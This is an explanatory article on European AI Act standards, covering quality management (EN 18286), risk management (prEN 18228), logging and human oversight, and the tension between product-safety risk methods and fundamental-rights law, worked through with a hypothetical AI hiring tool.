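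The draft also needs both ideas of risk. One clause covers threats to the management system itself, such as a shortage of qualified staff, and another covers the risks an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. In a note, the drafters tell readers not to confuse the two kinds of risk.

### The citation and its limits

Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, identifies the act citing the standard as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and lists the standard as applying from 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es dates the Commission's announcement five days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, confirms that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October and that the others were still in development.

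EN 18286 therefore provides a structure, but most of the content is still missing. Under the draft's annex on the AI Act, a provider gets a presumption of conformity with the risk-management part of Article 17 only if it also uses a risk management system that meets Article 9. The standard meant to describe such a system, prEN 18228, is still in development.

The scope of the presumption is also legally unclear. When the European Commission requested the standards, it described the presumption as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The draft's annex nevertheless lists Article 17 among the provisions for which the standard would confer the presumption. The annex alone can't extend the law, so a provider that wants to rely on the presumption should check the citing decision and the amended Act.

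### Better conduct or better paperwork?

The best argument for management systems is that they can uncover causes of harm that no test of a model would find. An internal auditor at the employer, for instance, could ask for the sampling records and discover that recruiters had stopped sampling low-ranked applications. Management requirements also stay useful as technology changes. A duty to reassess a system after every significant change makes sense for both a simple scoring formula and a large language model, whereas a test written for one may be useless for the other.

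CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on accountability. ANEC has good reason to want them, because consumers can't inspect how a provider works, while an authority can demand its records.

One objection is that companies learn to produce the records and do little else. A serious example is Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants whose quality system was assessed by the certification body TÜV Rheinland under EU medical-device law. According to the European Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight inspections between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined the company's business records or ordered checks on the implants. In 2010 French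 authorities found that the company had been using industrial silicone.

That was deliberate fraud, and one fraud can't show how often certification fails. But an AI provider could pass an audit with a poor test plan without hiding anything, because an auditor can confirm that the provider followed its plan without assessing whether the plan was good.

There is broader evidence on ISO 9001, a much older standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted it with similar companies that didn't, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching can only partly correct for that. ISO 9001 also isn't a safety standard.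 Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a company which becomes better organised will also do much less harm.

For AI, there is more evidence that companies adopt management standards than that the standards reduce harm. Amazon Web Services announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for several AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced one in January 2025. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* reports that the standard is now available in German. Certification companies advertise beside the entry for EN 18286 in the iTeh Standards catalogue. This shows that companies see commercial value in a certificate. To find out whether certification reduces harm, researchers would have to compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies with similar products. Incident reports under the AI Act may eventually make that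 possible.

The checklist that the European Commission uses to review harmonised standards for EU product law favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources. Article 17 of the AI Act made an exception necessary, because it explicitly requires procedures for managing resources and an accountability framework.

The paperwork criticism is therefore partly right. Management standards are useful for the conduct they can govern, but a buyer or regulator should not accept conformity as proof that a product is safe. EN 18286 improves on ISO/IEC 42001 because it ties the management system to legal duties for each product, but it still has two weaknesses. The draft requires providers to write their documents "for an audience of auditors", yet the AI Act lets providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves,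 so no outsider need read those documents before the sale. The draft also requires providers to set limits for acceptable test results but lets them decide what those limits are.

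## Standards for the risks of a particular AI system

A provider deciding what test result is good enough for its hiring tool first needs a way to judge the tool's risks. CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard for this, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft), to support Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management. The 71-page draft went out for comment in May 2026 and is for sale. A free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), includes the contents list, introduction and scope, and a longer extract in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* adds most of the definitions. The clause headings show the order of the work. The best free source on what some of the clauses contain is VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a summary that the German electrical engineering association published about ten weeks before the draft came out.

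This is a product standard, so a provider applies it to one AI system at a time. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to organisations. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people in one of those ways.

The scope seems to have narrowed during drafting. The English scope of the May draft addresses only providers, while a Slovenian description still in the iTeh Standards catalogue, apparently of the older scope, addresses everyone who provides, uses or is affected by AI. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the committee finished its text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission while a revised scope was still awaiting approval.

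### A method from medical devices

The AI draft is modelled on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It takes its definition of a "risk management file" from ISO 14971, and its definitions of severity and risk management from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft medical-device standards. Its headings also closely match those of ISO 14971. Both documents start with management's responsibilities, the competence of staff, a plan and a file of records, then cover risk analysis, evaluation, control, the overall residual risk, a review before release, and monitoring afterwards. The AI draft adds clauses on testing and on the system's life cycle, and gives much more space to deciding which risks are acceptable.

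ISO 14971 was an obvious choice because it already works for medical devices as different as thermometers and pacemakers. It sets out how to reason about risk, and the manufacturer supplies the facts. Some high-risk AI systems are medical devices, so their makers already know the method.

ISO 14971 doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. VDE points out that it concentrates on physical safety, while providers under the AI Act must also assess discrimination and intrusions on privacy. The draft has an annex on fundamental rights for this purpose.

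Benefits are a less obvious problem. ISO 14971 has a clause on benefit-risk analysis that lets a manufacturer justify a risk that fails its criteria by showing that the medical benefit outweighs it. This is reasonable when the patient who bears the risk also stands to gain. With the hiring tool, the employer saves time but the applicants bear the risk. The AI draft has no heading for benefit-risk analysis. Benefits could still influence the criteria for acceptable risk, but at least the draft's structure doesn't encourage a provider to weigh the recruiters' saved hours against the applicants' lost interviews.

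### From intended purpose to harm

Risk analysis starts with the system's intended purpose. The draft uses the Act's definition, which covers the context and conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. If the provider's brochure advertises the hiring tool "for every vacancy", the intended purpose includes warehouse jobs, even if the manual mentions only office jobs.

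If neither document mentions warehouse jobs, using the tool for them is probably *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour. In the draft, the term covers unintentional misuse too. The provider therefore has to analyse the switch to warehouse jobs even if it writes a narrower manual that leaves them out.

Next the provider identifies which characteristics of the system could affect safety or rights, and works out how each could lead to harm. An annex to the draft describes a chain with four links. Three of them, hazard, hazardous situation and harm, have public definitions. The other, "risk scenario", appears to replace the "sequence of events" that ISO 14971 places between the hazard and the hazardous situation.

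| Link | Meaning | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model undervalues careers with long breaks. |
| Risk scenario | The events that expose someone to the hazard | A good applicant who spent four years caring for a parent applies, and the tool scores the application. |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance in which people are exposed to a hazard | The application has a wrongly low rank when recruiters start working down the list. |
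| Harm | Damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights | The applicant loses an interview. |

Writing out the chain helps a provider see the different places where it can be broken. The provider could retrain the model, have the software flag applications with career breaks, or get recruiters to read further down the list. The chain also shows why the same hazard can be serious at one employer and trivial at another. If recruiters read every application, they only read the low-ranked ones later.

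System-safety engineers use "hazard" for a dangerous state of the whole system, which is closer to what the draft calls a hazardous situation. A team that draws on both traditions should therefore agree on its terms first.

Under the draft's definition, interference with someone's rights is harm even if that person is unaware of it. This matters for hiring because applicants seldom learn why they weren't interviewed. Losing an interview to discrimination plainly interferes with a fundamental right, but losing one to a random error may not, and the provider would need legal advice to decide which cases qualify. The calculation below counts every lost interview.

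### Estimating the risk of lost interviews

The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A note adds that the probability includes people's exposure to a hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. ISO 14971 has an annex that divides the probability in a similar way:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs. P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. P is the probability of harm.

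The following illustrative figures replace the ones used earlier for the same employer. The tool wrongly ranks 2% of the 50,000 applications low (P1), which is 1,000 applications a year. Of those applicants, 30% lose an interview as a result (P2). The other 70% are still above the cut-off or would have missed out on an interview anyway. So 300 people a year are harmed. If recruiters spot-check low-ranked applications and rescue some of the good ones, P2 falls to 20% and the number harmed falls to 200.

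| | P1 | P2 | P | People harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model, no spot checks | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 300 |
| Present model, spot checks | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 200 |
| Better model, no spot checks | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 150 |
| Better model, spot checks | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |

The provider can estimate P1 from its own tests if it has a sound way to decide who is a good applicant. It has much less influence over P2, which depends on how many vacancies the employer has, how far down the list recruiters read, and whether they make the spot checks. P2 may be different for each customer of a provider that has 100 of them. Yet the standard places requirements on the provider and not the employer.

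Suppose the provider writes in its file that P2 is 20%, because its instructions tell recruiters to make spot checks. The recruiters make them for three months and then stop. If applications arrive evenly through the year, 50 people lose an interview in the first three months and 225 in the other nine. The file still has an estimate of 200 for the year, but the true figure is 275, and the provider's own tests would not reveal the difference.

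The cautious approach would be to use 30% until there is evidence that customers make the checks. This would also give the provider a reason to build the checks into its software or to ask customers for data. A provider that is allowed to assume recruiters follow instructions can lower its estimate just by adding a paragraph to the manual.

P1 and P2 can also affect each other, as with the nurse who stops checking a chatbot that is usually right. With the better model, the recruiters' spot checks find half as many mistakes. If the recruiters stopped checking as a result, P2 would rise back to 30%. The provider would have expected the better model to cut the number of people harmed from 200 to 100, but it would fall only to 150.

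Severity is harder to quantify, and the draft doesn't require numbers for it. Missing one interview harms someone who has been out of work for a year far more than someone with several other offers. The draft's definition of a *vulnerable group* can include people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, so a provider should not assume that the average applicant represents all applicants.

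### From the estimate to the market

In the evaluation step, the provider compares each estimate with its *risk acceptability criteria*, the rules for deciding whether it may accept a risk. The clause on criteria comes before the clause on analysis because a provider that already knows its tool harms 300 people will be tempted to choose a limit of 350. If this provider chose a limit of 250 lost interviews for every 50,000 applications, the current model would pass only with spot checks.

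Testing has its own clause, with headings for a test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. A real-world test takes place where people will actually use the system and, according to the draft, may need participants' informed consent. For the hiring tool, one employer's recruiters could work with the ranking as usual while a separate team read all the applications and counted the good ones that the recruiters had missed. A laboratory test could help to estimate P1, but only a real-world test gives direct evidence about P2. The result would probably still be too favourable, because recruiters in a month-long trial would know they were being watched and would not have had time to get bored with the task.

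If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it. VDE describes a three-stage hierarchy in which the provider first tries to make the design inherently safe, then adds protective measures, and relies on information and training for users only as a last resort. Retraining the model to score careers with breaks properly would be a design measure. A protective measure might be software that blocks bulk rejections until a recruiter has opened a sample of the applications. Telling recruiters in the manual to make spot checks belongs in the last stage.

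Article 9 already requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and it reserves mitigation measures for risks that they cannot eliminate. VDE therefore overstates the difference between Article 9 and the standard when it says that only the standard sets an order of preference. The standard turns Article 9's order into a sequence that a reviewer can follow. A reviewer who found a risk addressed only by a paragraph in the manual could ask what design changes the provider had considered and why it had rejected them.

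The provider then verifies that it has put the controls in place and evaluates the *residual risk* that remains. It must also evaluate the residual risks together, under separate criteria. If the hiring tool had five hazards that each caused 100 people to lose an interview, each would fall within a limit of 250, but together they could harm 500 people. According to VDE's summary, a provider may not put a system on the market if its overall residual risk is unacceptable, and if the risk is acceptable, the provider must describe it in the instructions for use. The employer should therefore learn about the lost interviews from the instructions, which the applicants don't receive.

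After a final review the system can go on sale, but the provider must continue to collect information, review it and act on it. In the hiring example, the provider could discover through this monitoring that the spot checks have stopped. Its estimate would then return to 300, above its own limit of 250, and it would have to reduce the risk again. Without information from the employer, it would still believe that the tool met the limit.

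### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

All of this depends on a limit the provider chooses. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope of ISO 14971 has a nearly identical sentence about manufacturers.

The practical reason for this choice is that tolerance for error depends on the use, as Bisconti and Galisai argue about horizontal standards in general. Tolerance varies even within hiring, where a missed applicant matters less if the employer invites everyone to apply again next month.

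Standards committees may also lack the authority to set acceptable levels of risk. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended, which leaves providers to judge the level of risk and choose suitable measures. For instance, the Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but doesn't define how effective is enough. If legislators declined to fix the levels, a committee of volunteers has a weak claim to decide how many people may lose a chance of a job.

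The case against letting the provider set the limit is that it earns money when the tool goes on sale, while the applicants bear the harm. Two providers could have identical tools that each harm 300 people per 50,000 applications. One might set its limit at 250 and spend another six months on its model, while the other sets its limit at 400 and starts selling. If both documented their reasoning properly, both could claim conformity, but the provider with the lower limit would have lost six months of sales.

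The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Managers at a software company are not well placed to say what those values are. Requiring objective criteria helps only partly. The draft has an annex on objective evidence for setting criteria, and a provider could collect some that is useful, such as how many good applicants recruiters miss when they work without the tool. If that number were 500, 300 would be an improvement. But a provider couldn't tell from this comparison whether society accepts 300, particularly if the good applicants being missed are now different people.

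The state of the art offers some protection, because the draft expects a provider to consider it when judging whether a system is fit for the market. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also treats "state of the art" as one of the Act's criteria, along with whether controls are "appropriate". A provider whose tool missed three times as many good applicants as its competitors' tools would struggle to defend a limit that allowed this. However, the draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research, so it offers less protection if every hiring tool on the market is equally poor.

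Article 9's duty to reduce risk by design still applies below the provider's limit. If the provider in the example could feasibly switch to the better model, cutting the number harmed from 200 to 100, it couldn't refuse merely because 200 is already under its limit of 250. An authority could challenge a refusal, but once the Commission had cited the standard, the presumption of conformity would mean that the authority had to prove the provider had breached the duty.

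Defenders of the draft can cite a partial precedent in ISO 14971, under which medical-device makers have set their own criteria for years. In the EU, however, an outside body has to assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class before they go on sale, so someone other than the manufacturer examines the reasoning. Providers of hiring tools can assess themselves. It is tolerable for a provider to set its own criteria if an outsider reviews them, or to assess itself if someone else has set the limit, but the hiring tool would have neither safeguard before sale.

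The committee is right not to set numerical risk limits in a standard that covers every sector, but it could constrain how providers choose them. It could require each provider to fix and date its criteria before testing, consult the people who would bear the risk, and give customers the criteria along with the residual risk. The draft's definitions already provide some support for consultation. According to a note, consultation is useful for defining acceptability criteria, and under the draft, "proxies" such as advocacy groups and independent experts can represent those affected. But notes don't create requirements, so the effect depends on whether the clause on criteria uses "shall" or only "should" for consultation.

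### Logs, transparency and human oversight

The provider needs records of what happens after the sale, since so much depends on it. prEN 18228 cites a companion draft, prEN 18229-1, under the outdated title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". The committee has divided the subject, and the version that went out for comment in May, available in part in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging. Transparency is now in Part 2, as listed in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and human oversight is in Part 3. As recently as March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still had transparency and human oversight together in Part 3.

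The logging draft requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The logs must help people identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor how the system is working. Additional rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

The provider decides how much to log by checking the characteristics of the hazardous situations in its risk analysis against a table. If a situation could cause irreversible harm, for example, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. A lost interview is arguably irreversible, because by the time anyone notices, the employer has given the job to someone else. The Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, but an applicant who suspects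 discrimination may take longer than that to find evidence, so a provider that takes the clause seriously would keep its logs for longer.

The definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so a week in which no recruiter opened a low-ranked application could count as one. If the provider decided to log it, the employer would have a warning that the spot checks had lapsed, and the provider could correct its value for P2. Logging the type of vacancy would also reveal the switch to warehouse jobs. The draft's note on traceability supports this, since the logs are expected to show whether the system was operating within its intended purpose.

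But a log only helps if someone looks at it, and the employer may hold the data and never send it to the provider. Detailed records of recruiters' clicks are also a form of workplace surveillance. The contents list has headings for privacy and for repeatedly reviewing which events to log, so the committee has at least anticipated that more logging isn't always better.

The other two parts concern the people who use the system. According to VDE's summary of the Act's requirements, which these parts have to support, the instructions for use must explain the system's purpose, limits, residual risks and required input data. Human oversight must be effective, with ways for people to intervene or stop the system, and must reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust an output because a machine produced it. For the hiring tool, Part 3 may matter more than the logging draft, because recruiters'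 attention largely determines P2, and logging can reveal that recruiters have stopped checking but can't correct it.

Dividing the work also creates coordination problems. The risk draft and the logging draft list each other as normative references, meaning documents whose content forms part of a standard's requirements, so a change to one can alter the other. They already differ slightly on what a hazard is. Both define it as a "potential source of harm", but a note in the risk draft says that cyber threats can be hazards, while the logging draft counts threats to the AI system itself only if they are a source of harm.

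### After the 2026 enquiries

Neither draft is a finished standard. The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026 for the risk draft, prEN 18228, and on 28 May for the logging draft, prEN 18229-1. National comment periods for the risk draft differ. ISS (2026) lists 6 July as the closing date, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body, gives a period of 11 September to 11 November. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the closing date for Part 3, on human oversight. The iTeh Standards catalogue still lists the risk and logging drafts at the enquiry stage, and the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists them as under development.

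CEN and CENELEC may put prEN 18228 to a formal vote next, or they may skip that step. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced that they could publish AI standards directly after a positive enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, a consumer group that objected in the autumn to self-set criteria could have its objection accepted and still see the first edition published unchanged. They did hold a formal vote on EN 18286, however.

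The catalogue's planned publication dates are 30 March 2027 for the risk standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. The Commission would then have to review and cite them, which took about two and a half months for EN 18286. At that pace, the risk standard would gain legal effect in mid-June and the logging standard in mid-August, less than four months before the duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027.

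## Treating fundamental rights as risks

A provider that applies prEN 18228 handles the risk of discrimination in the same way as the risk of a burn or a broken bone, and may accept some of that risk. Judges in rights cases instead ask whether there was a good enough reason for what happened to a particular person, and give much less weight to how often it happens to others.

### How rights came into a product law

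The EU's system of harmonised standards developed around safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) notes that the 2012 regulation on European standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment but not fundamental rights. A 2019 regulation on product checks refers to "any other public interest", which could include rights but doesn't name them. The AI Act is the first law to protect fundamental rights through harmonised standards and the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU rules.

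One reason is that the EU has no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights, so most of the Act rests on its power to harmonise the rules of the single market. According to the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), measures to protect any right except privacy will therefore probably have to be balanced against the aim of letting AI systems move freely between countries.

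The Act is also a political compromise. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, explains the Act's approach to risk management as an attempt to reconcile protecting rights with the benefits that legislators expected from AI. Legislators need a way to sort AI systems if different systems are to face different rules, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that risk serves this purpose.

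Product rules also have a practical advantage because they apply before a tool is sold. Discrimination law depends heavily on complaints, and applicants can rarely complain when they don't know how a tool ranked them.

### Two tests for the same event

The product-safety method assumes that a provider can grade harm by severity, estimate its probability and accept some of it. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), takes its definition of severity from an earlier version of prEN 18228. Under that definition, the severity of a risk to rights depends on the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether those at risk are children or others who are disproportionately exposed.

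Courts start from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Article 52(1) sets out when a limitation on a right is lawful. Once a judge has found that there was an *interference*, meaning any limitation of a right, the questions are roughly these:

1. **Legal basis.** Does the law provide for the interference?
2. **Legitimate aim.** Does it serve a recognised public interest or protect someone else's rights?
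3. **Necessity.** Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the same aim?
4. **Proportionality.** Is the aim important enough to justify the burden on this person, and does the essence of the right survive?

An interference with a fundamental right is a violation unless it can be legally justified. For a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, no interference can be justified.

Courts also grade harm, so the contrast is not simply between numbers and principles. Gasiola and colleagues cite rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice had to measure how serious an interference was before deciding whether it was proportionate. In *Bindl v Commission*, the court put an amount on the harm, ordering the Commission to pay €400 for unlawfully transferring a person's data outside the EU. But judges use seriousness to help determine how strong the justification must be, and they award damages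 after finding that someone broke the law. In either case, the judge does not discount the harm for being unlikely.

### Five refusals in 50,000 applications

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool adds a timed questionnaire. An applicant who cannot use a keyboard dictates her answers through speech software, which is slower than typing. She asks for more time, but the employer has no procedure for such requests and nobody replies. When her time runs out, the tool removes her application from the list. Of the 50,000 applications a year, 20 come from people who use speech software, and the tool removes five of those applications.

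Five refusals would be only 2% of the provider's limit of 250 lost interviews. Even if the provider rated each refusal as severe, it could still accept the risk by citing its probability of 0.01%.

A court would very probably find the refusal unlawful. The Charter mainly binds public authorities, but private employers have similar duties under the EU's 2000 Employment Equality Directive and the national laws implementing it. An employer must take appropriate measures to give disabled people access to employment, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Comparing applicants under equal conditions is a legitimate aim, but the employer could pursue it and still grant extra time, at almost no cost. The 49,995 other applications wouldn't help its defence, and the result would be the same if she were the only person refused in ten years.

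The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If the ranking errors that deprive 300 people a year of an interview are random, they may violate nobody's right to equal treatment. The provider's file would then list these errors as a large risk, even though a court might find no violation, and list the five violations a court would find as a small risk.

Whether the refusals are rare also depends on what the provider counts. Gasiola and colleagues show that a harm can be improbable in a single interaction but almost certain to occur within a year.

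| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The tool removes a given application for this reason | 0.01% |
| The tool removes a given application from a speech-software user | 25% |
| The tool removes at least one such application in a year | 99.3%, if the failures are independent |

These figures all describe the same tool. The second is the most useful for detecting discrimination because it shows how the tool treats the people at risk. But a provider that wants to sell the tool has a reason to report the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of selective reading "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

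An ordinary test might miss the problem. In a random sample of 1,000 applications, there would be a 67% chance that none came from a speech-software user and a 90% chance that none showed this failure. A provider that treats "never observed" as "probability zero" would then record no risk, and would have an incentive to collect little data. A more cautious provider would use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so zero failures in 1,000 applications would be treated as a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 150 applications a year. Testing the questionnaire with people who use speech software would be better still.

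Gasiola and colleagues think that grading risks can be reconciled with protecting rights if the assessor judges severity first and considers probability afterwards. Multiplying probability by severity gives a low score to a terrible harm that seldom happens. They argue that the Act can't work this way, since it bans some uses, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, whatever the probability of harm.

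That would alert the provider to the five refusals before a small percentage could obscure them. But a very low probability could still lower the classification at the second stage, so this would reduce the disagreement with the court but not remove it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) offers a different sequence, using a tool that predicts reoffending as its example. The assessor estimates likelihood and severity, then applies a balancing test to the result. This would catch the refusals only if the test also applied to small risks.

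### The critics' case

*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) describes the AI Act as having a "dual soul", a phrase from *The Mixed Nature of the AI Act* (Almada and De Gregorio, 2025). The phrase means that the Act is product legislation but also addresses threats to fundamental rights and democracy. *The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) warns that this combination can fail if it doesn't account for the structural differences between the two legal traditions.

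The speech-software case illustrates one such difference. Product safety is largely about how much harm is tolerable across all users, whereas a right belongs to an individual and exists partly to protect people who are too few to affect an average.

Gornet and Maxwell reach the firmest conclusion, that technical standards cannot be used to certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to determine them. A safety standard can specify how long a door must resist fire, but they argue that a fairness threshold would amount to an accepted level of discrimination, and that companies could stop improving their products once they were "fair enough". They also expect people to misread the CE mark as proof that an AI system respects their rights, although a system can carry the mark without a public authority's approval.

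prEN 18228 avoids part of this criticism by leaving the limits to providers, but Gornet and Maxwell wanted regulators and judges to decide what is acceptable.

Legislatures and courts normally decide how to balance rights that conflict with each other or with a public interest. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and Gornet and Maxwell note that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. According to Davis and Schmidt's *Standardised bias?* (2025), such bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the difficult questions themselves, but may never reach consensus if they seek it among groups whose interests diverge. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems it covers.

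The Employment Equality Directive sets minimum protections, and EU countries can add to them. In Germany, public employers must invite severely disabled applicants to an interview unless they obviously lack the qualifications for the job. If a German city council used the hiring tool, wrongly ranking such an applicant low could lead the council to break this duty. The same rank at a private company would raise a different legal question. A provider that sells the tool throughout the EU therefore has to check national law before applying the same criteria everywhere.

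MediaLaws' *Pre-Deployment Matrix* (2025) is a template that lists the Charter's rights, with columns for intensity, effort of remediation and likelihood. It uses the same columns for the prohibitions of torture and slavery, even though no likelihood of torture or slavery is low enough to be acceptable.

The numbers assigned to a scale's levels also matter. Some researchers propose scales on which each level is a multiple of the one below. The table compares equal steps with steps that double, for a provider that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and grades severity as low, medium, high or very high.

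| | Likelihood | Severity | Score with severity levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score with severity levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful refusal of a disabled applicant | 2 | Very high | 8 | 16 |
| Interview lost through random error | 5 | Medium | 10 | 10 |

The random errors are the more urgent problem on the first scale and the refusals are more urgent on the second, although the tool is the same. Whoever chose the scale decided, probably without noticing, how many lost interviews are as bad as one act of discrimination.

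Gasiola and colleagues suggest deriving the order of severity from court decisions, since each ruling that one interest outweighs another ranks the two. This would make the order less arbitrary, but a ranking shows only which of two harms is worse, not by how much, so it can't justify multiplying the severity grades by a probability.

### What a standard can still do

Much of this criticism is correct, but it isn't a reason for standards to ignore rights. Someone has to set the questionnaire's time limit before the tool goes on sale, and no court will have ruled on it by then. Without a standard, an engineer might choose ten minutes because it seemed reasonable and never write down why. The provider would then have made a decision that affects disabled applicants without realising it.

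An authority can also challenge a written criterion. It can object, for example, if the provider's file records that the provider accepted up to 250 lost interviews and treated disability as one cause among many. The AI Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law request the documents. Rejected applicants have no general right to read the file, so the value of this reply depends on whether those bodies have the staff and the will to examine it.

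Following the standard doesn't change the legal test either. The presumption of conformity covers duties under the AI Act and gives no protection under discrimination law. The applicant who ran out of time could still sue the employer and win, even if the provider had followed every clause. The practical danger is that an employer may believe a tool with a CE mark has already passed the legal test, and stop looking for problems.

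Critics and defenders agree more about procedure than about thresholds. Gornet and Maxwell accept that standards can define tools, a common vocabulary and a method for managing risks or assessing effects on rights. A committee could go further and require providers to answer a court's questions in writing, while leaving it to the court to decide whether the answers are good enough. For the timed questionnaire, the record might look like this:

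| What a court would ask | What the provider would record |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The equality laws that apply in each country where it sells the tool |
| Legitimate aim | That the time limit is meant to make applicants' answers comparable |
| Necessity | Whether it tried extra time, or no limit, and why it rejected any alternative |
| Proportionality | What employers gain from the limit, and which applicants bear the burden |

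An auditor could check that the record exists and that someone qualified wrote it. The necessity row would be the most useful in this case, because the provider would have to justify refusing extra time and would struggle to do so.

No procedure can guarantee that an AI system will never cause a rights violation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised an earlier version of the law for requiring providers to reduce residual risks "as far as possible", which they considered unworkable if interpreted narrowly. A rule against every conceivable interference with rights would have the same problem. But a standard could allow providers to accept some uncertainty about unknown failures while forbidding them to leave a known unlawful pattern in place because it is rare.

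Consultation would help find such patterns. An annex to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 recommends identifying the groups that a system could harm, agreeing what the consultation is for, choosing methods that are accessible to those groups, and reporting back on the outcome. It also recommends starting before design begins. A provider that followed this advice would probably have heard about speech software before it wrote the questionnaire. However, the annex is *informative*, meaning that it gives guidance and contains no requirements.

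Article 27 of the AI Act separately requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A private company using AI to hire its own staff would normally not be covered. The ADAPT Centre's contribution overstates the duty's scope by describing it as mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC have also considered a standard for this kind of assessment, which AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights* listed at the pre-draft stage in October 2024.

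### What the drafters have done

Most of the specific guidance on rights in prEN 18228 is in Annex C, "Fundamental rights considerations", which is also informative. The annex is about five pages long in the September edition, according to the contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The headings suggest that the drafters took the critics' concerns seriously. One part covers how the protection of rights varies, including who is legally obliged to respect them and the scope, strength and character of that protection. The drafters may use "strength" to distinguish rights that allow justified limits from those that allow none. Another part covers how to assess the extent of an interference with a right and set risk acceptability criteria for it.

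Courts accept some interferences with fundamental rights, so the idea of an acceptable interference isn't contradictory. The main question is whether a provider may accept an interference because it is rare or only because it is justified. No heading in Annex C mentions legal basis, legitimate aim, necessity or proportionality. The text under the headings may address them, but an informative annex can't oblige a provider to address them.

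Rights lawyers have had a formal way to contribute to the work since January 2026, when CEN and CENELEC signed an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and governments. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026), the agency will advise the AI committee on fundamental rights, join discussions and submit contributions. The agreement runs for an initial three years, with a review each year. In its own announcement, FRA welcomed the chance to contribute its research findings and expertise.

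This meets a need that people involved in the process had identified. Shaw (2024) drew on work done in the committee on behalf of Equinet, a network of equality bodies, to argue in *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?* that standards on rights require experts in human rights law. But the agreement came late for prEN 18228, because the committee had finished the text the month before. FRA could still influence the revisions after the public enquiry, but only as a non-voting adviser.

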